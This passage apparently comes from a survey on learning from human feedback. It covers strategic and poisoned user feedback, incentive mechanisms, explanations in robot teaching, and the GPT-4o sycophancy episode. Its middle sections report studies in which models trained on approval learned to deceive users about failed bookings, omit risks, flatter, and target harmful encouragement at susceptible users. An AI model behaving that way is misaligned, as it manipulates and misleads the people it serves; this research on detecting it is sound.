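Training on one user's preferences can damage abilities that every user needs. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning, trained it further on each dataset, and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. The table shows the percentage of pairs it judged correctly.

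| Training | Safety | Reasoning | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 84 | 96 |
| P-SOUPS, separate model per user | 82 | 77 | 76 |
| P-SOUPS, one model for everyone | 70 | 58 | 65 |
| Personal-LLM, separate model per user | 88 | 83 | 94 |
| Personal-LLM, one model for everyone | 83 | 75 | 91 |

On TL;DR, separate models lost nothing on these three measures. Dong and colleagues call the losses on the other datasets a "personalization tax" and say it reduces safety by up to 20%. But their detailed results show that separate models lost at most 10 points on safety, and that the 20-point drop was in ordinary chat.

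The name is also misleading, because the model trained on everyone's answers lost more than the separate models on every measure in the table. The damage seems to come from further training on this feedback, particularly when the answers contradict each other, rather than from fitting a model to one person. The scores measure the reward models' judgments, and an assistant trained with these models might behave better or worse than the scores suggest.

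With reward features, a new user's answers change only that user's weights, so a user who misreports their preferences does not affect anyone else's assistant. Barreto and colleagues mention that developers could add features for agreed qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. A developer could then fix the weights on these features and let the user's answers change only the other weights, though Barreto and colleagues do not test this.

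Barreto and colleagues also suggest using the personal reward model only to choose among answers that an ordinary assistant has already written. If those answers are all accurate and ethical, the user's feedback will mainly affect matters of taste, such as style. In their simulations, the personal model chose from up to 40 answers per prompt, and its advantage over the ordinary reward model grew with the number of answers. But a larger set is more likely to include an answer that flatters the user's mistaken beliefs, and a reward model fitted to her choices may pick it.

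## Feedback distorted by users' aims or by the system itself

A user who approves of flattery every time has a high β and will answer the same way if the system repeats its questions next month. But her answers don't show what is good for her, because the flattery influenced them. Consistent answers can also mislead when a user chooses them to influence what the system does later. Both cases differ from the unintentional bias of someone who misjudges a spill, because the strategic user chooses her answers deliberately and the flattered user is responding to a system that was rewarded in training for pleasing her.

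### Answers meant to teach

People change their behaviour when they learn that it will train an AI. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game. In each of 24 rounds, a partner proposed a way to split $10. The participant could accept the offer or reject it, which left both players with nothing. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI that they would meet in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training. The first group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) but no more of the fair ones.

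These participants might have rejected unfair offers to get better ones for themselves later. A second experiment, with about 335 people, therefore added a group whose choices would train an AI that only other people would face. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people training an AI they would face themselves, and both groups did so more often than people who did not know of any training.

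Participants received only 5% of their winnings from one random round, so rejecting $3 cost them at most 15 cents. The training groups also saw a webcam icon in every round, so part of the effect may come from feeling watched. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman and colleagues report the same shift across five experiments. The shift persisted when participants played again knowing that their choices would no longer train anything, so a system can't recover people's ordinary behaviour just by switching off the training.

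Whether these answers are distorted depends on what the system is meant to learn. They are misleading evidence of which offers people accept in everyday life, but may be good evidence of which offers people think an AI should make. In reward-rational choice terms, the participants were choosing between future AIs as well as between $3 and nothing. A noisy-rational model that counted only the money would assign a negative β to anyone who rejected most offers.

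Users of personalised systems behave strategically too. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) gave 750 people a music player and told them different things about its algorithm. Participants who heard that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who heard that it mainly used listening time. Behaviour also differed depending on whether people expected personal recommendations at the end. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported behaving strategically on real platforms. Some said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it later. A system that treats ignored content as disliked will learn the wrong preferences from these users, even if they behave consistently.

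### Why exaggeration pays

A user has a reason to exaggerate whenever the system mixes her answers with other people's. Suppose the owner wants the mug 30 cm from the laptop, other owners want 20 cm on average, and the robot gives her answers a weight of one half. If she answers honestly, the robot puts the mug 25 cm away. If she asks for 40 cm, it puts the mug at the 30 cm she wants. Exaggerating stops working as the robot learns to give her answers more weight. After twenty such answers, the weight would be 0.83 and the robot would put the mug about 37 cm away.

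Exaggeration is harder to manage when two people share the robot and it averages their requests. If her partner wants 20 cm, honest answers again give 25 cm. She can get her 30 cm by asking for 40, but he can then get his 20 cm by asking for 0. If the slider runs from 0 to 40, she can't ask for more, so he gets his way only because the slider leaves him more room to exaggerate.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose a mechanism that removes the incentive to exaggerate. It charges each person for the harm that their answer does to everyone else, following a method that economists developed for auctions, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. The system picks the result that minimises everyone's total dissatisfaction according to their reports. Each person then pays

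charge = the others' dissatisfaction with this result − the least dissatisfaction they could have had without this person

For the mug, suppose each person's dissatisfaction is the squared distance between the result and what they want. The average of what they want then minimises total dissatisfaction. The table shows the owner's results if her partner reports 20 cm.

| Her report | Distance the robot keeps | Her dissatisfaction | Her charge | Total cost to her |
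|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 20 cm | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 30 cm (honest) | 25 cm | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 40 cm | 30 cm | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Honesty is her best choice whatever her partner reports. Her dissatisfaction plus the charge equals the sum of her dissatisfaction and his, apart from a constant that she can't affect. If she tells the robot the truth, it minimises that sum.

Park and colleagues use probabilities instead of distances. Each person divides 100% between the possible answers to a question, and the system combines these opinions. In their example, the system takes the lowest probability anyone gives each answer, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. One person favours the first of two answers by 60% to 40%, and everyone else favours the second by 80% to 20%. If everyone reports honestly, the first answer gets 33%. If its only supporter claims 87% instead of 60%, the first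 answer gets the 60% that person wanted.

The mechanism depends on strong assumptions:

- The designer must know how dissatisfaction grows and be able to express it in the same unit as the charge. If the owner minds every deviation twice as much as the formula assumes, her best report is about 33 cm, not 30.
- Each person must act alone. If two people want 30 cm and a third wants 20, the first two each have a total cost of 16.7 when everyone is honest. If both report 35 cm, it falls to 12.5.
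- Somebody must be able to collect the charge. Park and colleagues suggest a government agency that taxes people who give feedback, or a company that adjusts their pay. A home user is unlikely to pay for the right to rate her own robot.

Their experiments concern personalised reward models and ways of combining rewards, so they don't show whether real people would understand the charge or be honest because of it.

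*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without payments, a method that gives nobody a reason to misreport can in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit for k people. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which says that any such method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options.

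One method avoids this limit by adding an assumption and accepting a small incentive to misreport. It fits a reward model to each person, takes the median of each weight, and plans cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. If three people want a robot arm to stay 10, 20 and 30 cm away and the third claims to want 60, the mean rises from 20 to 30 cm but the median stays at 20. The incentive to misreport shrinks as people give more answers. The method assumes that the system can vary every feature independently, which is false for a robot arm if a wider path always takes longer. The median also ignores how far an unusual person's preference is from the others. If two people want 20 cm and one wants 50, the robot will keep 20 cm away.

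### Feedback meant to do harm

A user may also give false feedback to damage a shared model or make it serve their own ends. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic person can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. This is a worst case. Careless answers do much less damage because random errors partly cancel out, whereas a hostile user's answers all push in one direction. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports tests in which researchers randomly swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset of chat comparisons. To halve the average reward gap between good and bad answers, they had to corrupt about 16% of the labels for a small model and about 33% for a larger one.

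In the same tests, the reward models' accuracy, meaning the share of pairs they ranked correctly, did not fall in proportion to the reward gap, so a developer who checks only accuracy may miss a weakened model. As the labels got worse, the models also relied more on answer length.

Some users reward bad behaviour without trying to change the model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes a real chat log in which a user got an assistant to break its safety rules and then responded with approval. The user may simply have been pleased, but a system that trains on such approval will learn to break its rules more often.

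One common defence is to limit how much any one user can affect the model. If 999 users give ten answers each and one gives 1,000, that one user supplies about 9% of the data. A cap of ten answers per user reduces this to 0.1%, if nobody has several accounts. Using medians also limits influence, because an extreme answer counts no more than a moderate one on the same side of the median.

Another defence is to look for unusual raters and correct or discount them. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) describes a system that learns how to combine scores from several AI judges and still performed reasonably well with up to 20% of the human feedback contaminated. In a separate test with biased judges, a simple average explained up to 40% less of the variation in preferences, while learned combinations stayed fairly stable because they had estimated how each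 judge used the scale. But a check for outliers, like Dawid–Skene scoring, may remove an honest minority as well as a hostile user, because both can be consistent and far from the majority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends modelling differences between people explicitly, asking for richer feedback, and using voting rules that are harder to manipulate.

A developer can also use each user's feedback to update only that user's assistant, as with reward features. A hostile user can then damage only her own assistant, though what it helps her do may still affect other people.

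### When training rewards the system for influencing users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the researchers collected ratings of the latest model's answers and trained it to produce more answers like the approved ones. The table shows their four settings.

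| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking travel | News that the booking had worked | Claim success after an error, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after taking it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

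The model had safety training and at first behaved well in most settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

In a further experiment in the therapy setting, only some users were susceptible, meaning they might approve of harmful answers. The others rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from background information in the conversation and encouraged harmful behaviour almost only with them. This also happened when the background did not describe them as gullible.

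The other 98% of users offer no protection, because their good feedback only teaches the model how to treat them. Suppose a thumbs-up counts as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1, and that susceptible users approve of encouragement and reject good advice, while everyone else does the reverse. A model that gives everyone good advice earns 0.96 on average, and one that encourages everyone earns −0.96. A model that encourages only the susceptible users and gives everyone else good advice earns 1.

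The remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, reduced the harm only slightly but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Removing harmful conversations from the training data with another language model often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began discouraging users from booking, which was harder to detect. Lowering β for answers that a language model judges to be biased, as Horter and colleagues do, might fail in the same way if the judge misses subtle influence. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed little change, and none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

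These experiments show what training on approval can produce, but not how often it happens with real people. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers in these settings, and they call the set-up for risky advice unrealistic. The 2% result makes the findings more relevant because only a few real users would need to respond this way. Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with a separate model for each user, because such a model can learn tricks that work on one person. A model trained on paid raters' feedback usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on most raters.

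### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users after it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also found that the model's memory of earlier chats made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other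 changes.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the users' response. OpenAI judges such trials partly by the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped to train the model. If training on approval had taught the model to please people at their own expense, a trial that measured approval would have made this look like an improvement.

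*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), on OpenAI's forum, quotes an earlier statement in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers and, in some cases, to let volunteers try new models first. These commitments are not evidence that the changes worked, and OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs data. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

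### Why a high β is not enough

The hidden reward that β refers to is whatever explains a user's choices, including how good an answer seems at the time, so it may not match what benefits her.

The difference matters most for reliable users. Suppose an assistant fails to book a flight. A user who believes that the booking worked values the answer at 2, and an honest error message is worth −1 to her. If she gives a thumbs-up with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × value)), her ratings look like this:

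| Her β | Thumbs-up for the lie | Thumbs-up for the honest message |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 5% |

The more reliable user rewards lying more strongly. Giving her ratings extra weight because of her high β would make this worse. Calibration wouldn't reveal the problem if the system couldn't deceive her during the test tasks, and asking her again wouldn't help while she still believed the lie.

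Asking her again after the day of the flight would help. If she then values the same answer at −2, she will almost never approve of it. The system could collect immediate and later ratings for a sample of answers and measure how often they agree. This would estimate how well her immediate approval predicts the outcome, which β does not measure. The system could then trust her immediate ratings of tone, which rarely change, and wait for her later ratings of bookings.

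Later ratings are less useful when the harm takes years to appear or the user never discovers it. Someone whose assistant always agrees with her politics may be just as pleased a year later. To judge such answers, the system needs evidence that does not depend on her approval, such as a fact check or the judgment of someone the assistant has not been trying to please.

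## When explanations from the system improve feedback

What a user has seen of the system affects her answers, even if the system was never rewarded for influencing her. Designers can use this effect to get better answers. A *system explanation* is anything the system tells or shows the user about its behaviour, knowledge or uncertainty before it asks for feedback.

The coffee robot could show its owner what it has learned by carrying the mug along the path it currently rates best, which researchers call a rollout. It could show how sure it is, for example by slowing down where it is uncertain. It could also name a feature it lacks information about, such as the distance from the laptop.

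### What each explanation could change

Watching a rollout lets the owner demonstrate a correction if she notices what is wrong, but it can also shift her later ratings. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people trained a virtual dog with scripted behaviour. They tended to praise the dog's next step if it had behaved badly until then, and to criticise that step otherwise. A poor rollout may therefore raise the owner's next rating.

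If the robot shows how sure it is, the owner can decide where to focus her effort and when to stop. In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022), people guided a robot arm while a screen or a haptic display signalled the robot's uncertainty. They then demonstrated a second time only the part of the task where they believed the robot was uncertain.

Naming a feature should raise the owner's β for it, but she still has to work out what to show the robot, because she can't tell from the name alone what it would do wrong.

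Any of these explanations can also change what she believes the robot can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which priming people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. If the owner thinks the arm is steady, she may prefer a short path that passes 5 cm from the laptop. If the robot tells her that its arm can wobble by 5 cm, she will probably choose the wide path. She wants to keep the laptop dry in both cases, but her second answer is the better guide for a robot whose arm does wobble.

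### Finding the feature a person neglected

Merker and colleagues developed a method for deciding which feature to name, called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying. It uses their model with a separate β for each feature:

P(path) is proportional to exp(β₁w₁f₁ + β₂w₂f₂ + …)

Here f is a feature's value along the path and w is its weight. If the owner's β for the laptop is 0, the laptop's term disappears, so her demonstrations contain no information about its weight.

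The method has five steps:

1. The robot calculates how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations.
2. It compares this variance with simulated demonstrations, some by demonstrators who pursued the feature and some by demonstrators who ignored it.
3. It finds the most probable set of neglected features, after a language model has removed features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task.
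4. It names the neglected features and asks for new demonstrations.
5. It learns the reward from all the demonstrations together. For the neglected features, it uses a low β for the old demonstrations and a high β for the new ones. For the other features, it does the opposite.

Suppose that the simulated distances from the laptop have a standard deviation of 5 cm when the demonstrator attends to the laptop and 15 cm when she ignores it. The robot initially assigns equal probability to both possibilities. If the distances in the owner's five demonstrations have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the odds are about 15 to 1 that she ignored the laptop. If the standard deviation is 6 cm, the odds are about 6 to 1 that she attended to it.

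A wide spread could also mean that she doesn't care. The language model removes features that people in general would ignore, but it can't determine whether this owner cares about this laptop. Even if the laptop is an old one she plans to throw away, she may keep the mug clear of it because the robot asked her to focus on it. The robot would then learn a preference she doesn't have, and its high β would make it confident in that preference. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether the feature matters.

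The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm carrying a coffee cup. The reward had four features: distance from a laptop, distance from a person, height above the table and tilt of the cup. Simulated people gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, followed by up to five more that attended only to the features the robot had named. The robot learned the reward faster than one that named features at random, and came close to one that was told which features had been neglected. With four irrelevant objects added to the scene, it did at least as well as the random versions. These simulated people always did as the robot asked, so the researchers also ran a study with real people.

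### Twelve people and a real robot arm

Twelve people guided a real arm carrying a mug. Merker and colleagues told them that the mug should stay upright, close to the table and away from people and electronics, and reminded them of these goals before each part of the study. Everyone tried three ways of being asked, in varied order:

- Unguided: the robot asked for a demonstration and gave no other information.
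- Rollout: the robot first carried the mug along the path it currently rated best.
- Explanation: the robot named the feature it was uncertain about and asked the participant to focus on it.

For each version, participants gave three demonstrations for a robot that lacked information about distance from people and three for one that lacked information about distance from the laptop. The researchers combined these with a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much the learned reward improved. In the first row of the table, a value of 1 would equal the full range of reward across the test paths.

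| | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Average workload rating | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Explanations did significantly better than the other two versions, but the improvement was only about 2% of the range. Unguided demonstrations and demonstrations after a rollout made the learned reward slightly worse.

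Workload did not differ significantly between versions. Participants had to move the same arm over the same table in each one, so Merker and colleagues suggest that explanations might instead save effort by reducing the number of demonstrations needed. They could not test this because their study fixed that number.

Participants who preferred the explanation liked knowing what to concentrate on, while those who preferred the rollout liked having an actual path to correct. But after a rollout, participants often misidentified the feature the robot was missing. A single path shows how the robot handles all four features at once, and the most noticeable flaw may not be the most important.

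### Where the improvement came from

After an explanation, the robot gave demonstrations a high β for the named feature and a low β for the rest. It treated unguided demonstrations and those given after a rollout as equally reliable on every feature. Merker and colleagues therefore tested the effect of this weighting separately.

Without the special weighting, the reward change after explanations was −0.017, almost the same as in the other two versions. With the weighting in all three, explanations still looked slightly better, but the differences were not significant (p ≥ 0.183). Much of the gain therefore came from the robot having information about what the participant was attending to. The study was too small to rule out that explanations also made the demonstrations themselves somewhat more useful.

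The explanation still gave the robot a reason to assume that the person was focusing on the named feature. After an unguided request, she could have been focusing on any of the four. But a robot could also learn this by asking her after the demonstration what she had focused on. The other part of the weighting, which discounts the old demonstrations on the neglected feature as *Asking Smarter Questions* does, needs no explanation, since the robot can detect the neglect from the demonstrations' variance. Merker and colleagues' ablation applies both parts together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

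Participants responded to the explanations. Most reported emphasising the named feature, and their behaviour on the other features became more varied. When the robot named distance from people, for example, the standard deviation of participants' average distances from the laptop was 3.4 times as large as in the unguided version. This greater variation supports giving a low β to the features the robot did not name.

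The case for giving a high β to the named feature is weaker. Participants' average distance from the named object barely changed, while the differences between participants grew. For distance from people, the standard deviation rose from 0.022 without guidance to 0.099 with the explanation. Merker and colleagues found that some participants took the request to mean keeping the mug as far from the object as possible, while others came closer to show a safe working distance. A person can therefore attend closely to the right feature and still give the robot the wrong idea of what she wants. The researchers suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

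By design, the explanation always named the right feature. In real use, the robot could name the table when its owner had neglected the laptop. It would then discount the reliable information in her old demonstrations about the table and keep trusting the unreliable information about the laptop. If she followed the request, she might neglect the laptop even more in her new demonstrations. The study didn't measure how much harm this would do. It also assigned participants their goals and used the same old demonstrations for everyone, so the robot never had to work out what a participant had neglected.

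### Showing successes and failures

Rollouts helped much more in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (Gu, Croft and Kulić, 2024). Twenty-six people taught a simulated robot to reach goals on a grid, in rounds of five demonstrations. After each round, one group watched five *explanatory trajectories*, paths the robot would take from different starting points. The system matched the proportion of failures among these paths to the proportion across all starting points, rounding up the number of failures. The other group saw no paths until the end. Both groups saw the share of starting points from which the robot reached a goal.

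Everyone who watched the paths taught the robot to reach a goal from every starting point, and they needed fewer demonstrations than the other group. In that other group, six people used all ten rounds, and four of those six still did not succeed. Gu and colleagues measured understanding by asking participants to predict what the robot would do.

| Correct predictions out of five | No explanation | Explanatory trajectories |
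|---|---|---|
| Next move, after the first round | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Next move, at the end | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Final goal, after the first round | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Final goal, at the end | 3.9 | 4.8 |

The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the robot, how satisfied they were with it or how mentally demanding they found the task. A satisfaction survey alone would therefore not have shown the benefit.

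The task suited this kind of explanation. The robot learned a separate value for each square of the grid, so people had to demonstrate from many places, and the failures showed them which places they had missed. A failure to reach any goal is also easier to notice than a mug that passes slightly too close to a laptop. One participant who saw only the score gave up because the score did not change.

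A path was scored as successful if it reached any goal the participant had demonstrated. Participants were supposed to teach the robot to go to a preferred goal when it was close enough and to another goal otherwise, but a path to the wrong goal could still count as successful. The study therefore shows that explanatory trajectories help people cover the gaps in their teaching, but gives less evidence that the trajectories help a robot learn what someone prefers.

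The choice of paths matters too. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Sena and Howard showed people paths from various starting points. Teaching improved only when the paths showed how far the robot could generalise. Paths that started where people had already taught the robot, or from points they had chosen themselves, made no significant difference.

After giving feedback, users also need to find out whether it helped. According to *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), they tend to assume it did. Its online study compared several ways of showing an agent's old and new behaviour side by side. Participants judged the change most accurately when the system picked situations where the two differed noticeably. If the owner wrongly believes the robot has learned to avoid the laptop, she will stop correcting it, and the robot may treat her silence as approval.

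A rollout can also leave a person with the wrong idea of what the robot values. Suppose a delivery robot takes a two-step detour around some mud. This shows that it will go at least two steps out of its way to avoid mud, but not whether it would go four. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) studied a system that tested people's understanding after its demonstrations and gave more examples when they answered wrongly. Compared with a baseline, this reduced the regret of their test answers (how much reward those answers would have lost) by 43%. The study measured people's understanding of the robot, so it doesn't show whether they then gave better feedback.

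### Guessing the teacher's next move

The explanations described so far interrupt the teaching. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) instead had the learner show its guess while the person was teaching. In the online study, 87 people taught a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects near the bins belonged in the closest bin, and those further out belonged in the bin of the same shape. When a participant picked up an object, the character moved towards the bin it predicted. The participant then put the object in the right bin.

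This type of explanation should help only if the teacher is wrong about what the learner knows, because a teacher who could follow the learner's beliefs perfectly would gain nothing from the learner's guesses. Huang and colleagues therefore tested three kinds of learner.

| Learner | Effect of showing guesses on learning | Effect on teachers' estimates of what it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Started with no preference between rules | No difference | More accurate for both rules |
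| Started with a strong belief in the closest-bin rule | Better | No significant change |
| Had no feature for shape | Worse | More accurate for the shape rule |

The second learner kept guessing wrong about the outer objects, so people showed it more of them, which was what it needed. The third learner made similar mistakes and people responded in the same way, but it could not represent the rule they were teaching. The extra examples probably interfered with what it could learn. People also spent longer teaching this learner before they realised that it could not learn the rule. If it could have detected that it had no feature for shape, it could have saved them time by telling them. Bobu and colleagues' robot tries to detect this kind of gap.

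Participants always taught first without the guesses and then with them, so practice may explain part of the improvement, but it can't explain why results got better for one learner and worse for another.

Some learners also showed how sure they were by moving faster when they were more confident. They did not learn significantly more or less than learners that moved at a fixed speed, but people who saw the fixed speed tended to overestimate how well those learners understood the shape rule.

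In a second study, 17 people taught a real robot that looked towards the bin it guessed. The researchers did not explain what its gaze meant, and only nine participants realised that it showed the robot's guess. Others thought the robot was nodding or looking at where the object had come from. The robot learned more when it used its gaze, but only from the nine who understood the signal. Hardly anyone noticed that its head moved at different speeds. The sample was small, and Huang and colleagues advise treating these results as trends.

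People may give better feedback when the system shows them more clearly what it is learning. In a case study in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people taught a robot to assemble a chair. The robot made smaller errors when they could follow what it was learning, either on a monitor or through an augmented-reality headset and a vibrating wristband, than when they could only watch its movements.

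### When explanations do nothing or mislead

A system that chooses questions by information gain asks about cases where it can't predict the user's answer. If the system also shows its best guess and the reasons for it, the user sees them in the cases where the guess is most likely to be wrong.

*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020) tested this with a small program that learned to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $80,000. The program selected the people whose predictions were least certain for annotators to judge. Of the 36 annotators, a third saw only each person's details, a third also saw the program's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a bar chart of the details that contributed to it.

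The explanations did not make the program learn more. In the early stage, its accuracy rose by 13.7 percentage points with plain questions, 11.7 with predictions and 11.8 with explanations, and the differences were not significant. Compared with predictions alone, explanations helped annotators who had done well in a practice test but made the others less accurate by leading them to agree with more of the program's mistakes. Each group had only twelve people, so the evidence for this difference between annotators is weak.

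Explanations did have other benefits. Annotators who saw them trusted the program less when it was poorly trained and more when it was well trained. They also commented on a wider range of details, such as "Too much weight put into being married", while annotators who didn't see the charts wrote mostly about people's jobs. A system that could learn from such comments might gain more from its explanations than this one, which used only the yes-or-no judgments.

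In the largest study of harmful explanations, *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked paid raters whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker, which judged 88% of the sentences correctly overall, could show them different parts of its work. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. It judged only 60% of these correctly, compared with 69% for unaided raters.

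Jain and colleagues assigned a separate group of raters to each of ten versions, including one with no assistance. The table shows how three of these versions affected raters' accuracy.

| What raters saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71% | 62% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79% | 64% |
| Evidence, reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than without assistance |

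Reasoning and verdicts helped raters most when the fact-checker was right, but they did not improve overall accuracy. A loss of about 23 points on the sentences the fact-checker got wrong would cancel a gain of 15 points on the 60% it got right. Evidence alone was the only version that significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69% to 73%. It helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding a confidence score did not protect raters from a wrong verdict, even though the scores were fairly accurate. Showing two opposing arguments kept raters from relying too much on the fact-checker, but also stopped it from helping.

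The benefit disappeared as the raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided raters judged 83% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75% in the first. On the difficult sentences, evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the version with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate. Once a user has learned the task, the system may need to change or remove explanations that helped her at first.

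Other studies also indicate that the content of an explanation matters more than whether the system gives one. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that language models' explanations help people check claims, except when the explanations are wrong but convincing. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people did not follow wrong advice more often when explanations extracted relevant evidence and described how it affected the verdict than when they got no explanation. This is more encouraging than Jain and colleagues' result for reasoning and verdicts, but the 2026 paper warns that a system could still mislead people by quoting evidence selectively or out of context.

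A language model may also be a poor judge of which explanations help people. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people tried to tell whether texts were written by a person or an AI. For AI-written texts, they were right 65.3% of the time when the explanation pointed to words typical of AI writing, but 37.3% when it pointed to words typical of human writing. When a language model chose between explanations of AI-written texts, it picked those pointing to words typical of human writing 83.6% of the time. The accuracy figures show an association and may partly reflect differences between the texts, but they still suggest that developers should test explanations on people before using a language model's preferences to select them.

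All these tasks had right answers, so the researchers could tell when an explanation misled someone, which they couldn't do with personal preferences. If a chat assistant tells its user "I think you like short answers" and she then picks the short one, she may have recognised her own taste or accepted the suggestion. To check whether the explanation influences her, the assistant could randomly omit it from some questions. If she picks the short answer 80% of the time with the explanation but 60% without it, the explanation is influencing her choices. The assistant then shouldn't treat the 80% as independent support for its guess, though the test wouldn't show which choices reflect her real taste.

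### When an explanation is worth giving

In the studies where explanations improved learning, people had something useful to add but did not know the learner needed it. Gu and colleagues' participants could not see which starting points they had missed, and Huang and colleagues' second learner had a false belief that its teachers could not see. When the learner would have learned the rule anyway, showing its guesses to the teachers left them better informed but did not help it learn.

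The user also has to understand the explanation and be able to act on it. A gaze helped only the half of participants who interpreted it correctly, and the explanation "distance to the laptop" led some people to move closer and others to move away. Making a specific request or teaching users a rule for answering can reduce this ambiguity.

The learner must also be able to use the better answer. A learner with no feature for shape got worse when people tried harder to teach it, and Merker and colleagues' robot benefited only when it took into account what it had asked people to focus on. Adding explanations may bring no improvement if the system still interprets the answers in the same way.

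The explanation must also be right often enough, or be easy for the user to check. If naming the right feature improves the reward by G and naming the wrong one reduces it by L, naming a feature is worthwhile when the robot's probability of being right is greater than

L / (G + L)

If a wrong name does as much harm as a right one does good, the robot has to be right more than half the time. If a wrong name does three times as much harm, the robot has to be right more than 75% of the time. At odds of 15 to 1, as in the laptop example, the robot is 94% likely to be right, so it should name the laptop in both cases. At odds of 2 to 1, it is 67% likely to be right, so it should name the laptop only if the harm is no greater than the benefit. If the harm is three times as great, it could ask for an ordinary demonstration or first ask whether the distance from the laptop matters to her. No study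 here measures L for a robot that names the wrong feature, so a designer would have to estimate it by testing wrong explanations as well as right ones.

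## Training users and wording the question

Even if the owner knows which feature the robot is uncertain about, she may judge clips by a different standard from the one the robot assumes. Suppose a two-second clip shows the mug moving quickly towards the laptop and stopping just short of it. The same wishes could lead her to approve, because nothing has spilled and the coffee is on its way, or to disapprove, because the arm now has to back up and go round. To learn those wishes, the robot needs the right *preference model*, the assumed rule by which a hidden reward function produces her comparisons. A designer can change the model to fit the way the owner judges clips, or help her judge them the way the model assumes.

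### Two ways to judge a clip

The *partial return* of a clip is the total reward collected in it. Most methods, including that of Christiano and colleagues, assume that people compare clips by partial return. The *regret* of a clip measures how far it departs from the best available choices. If moves have predictable results, then

regret = best total possible from the clip's start − (reward collected in the clip + best total possible from its end)

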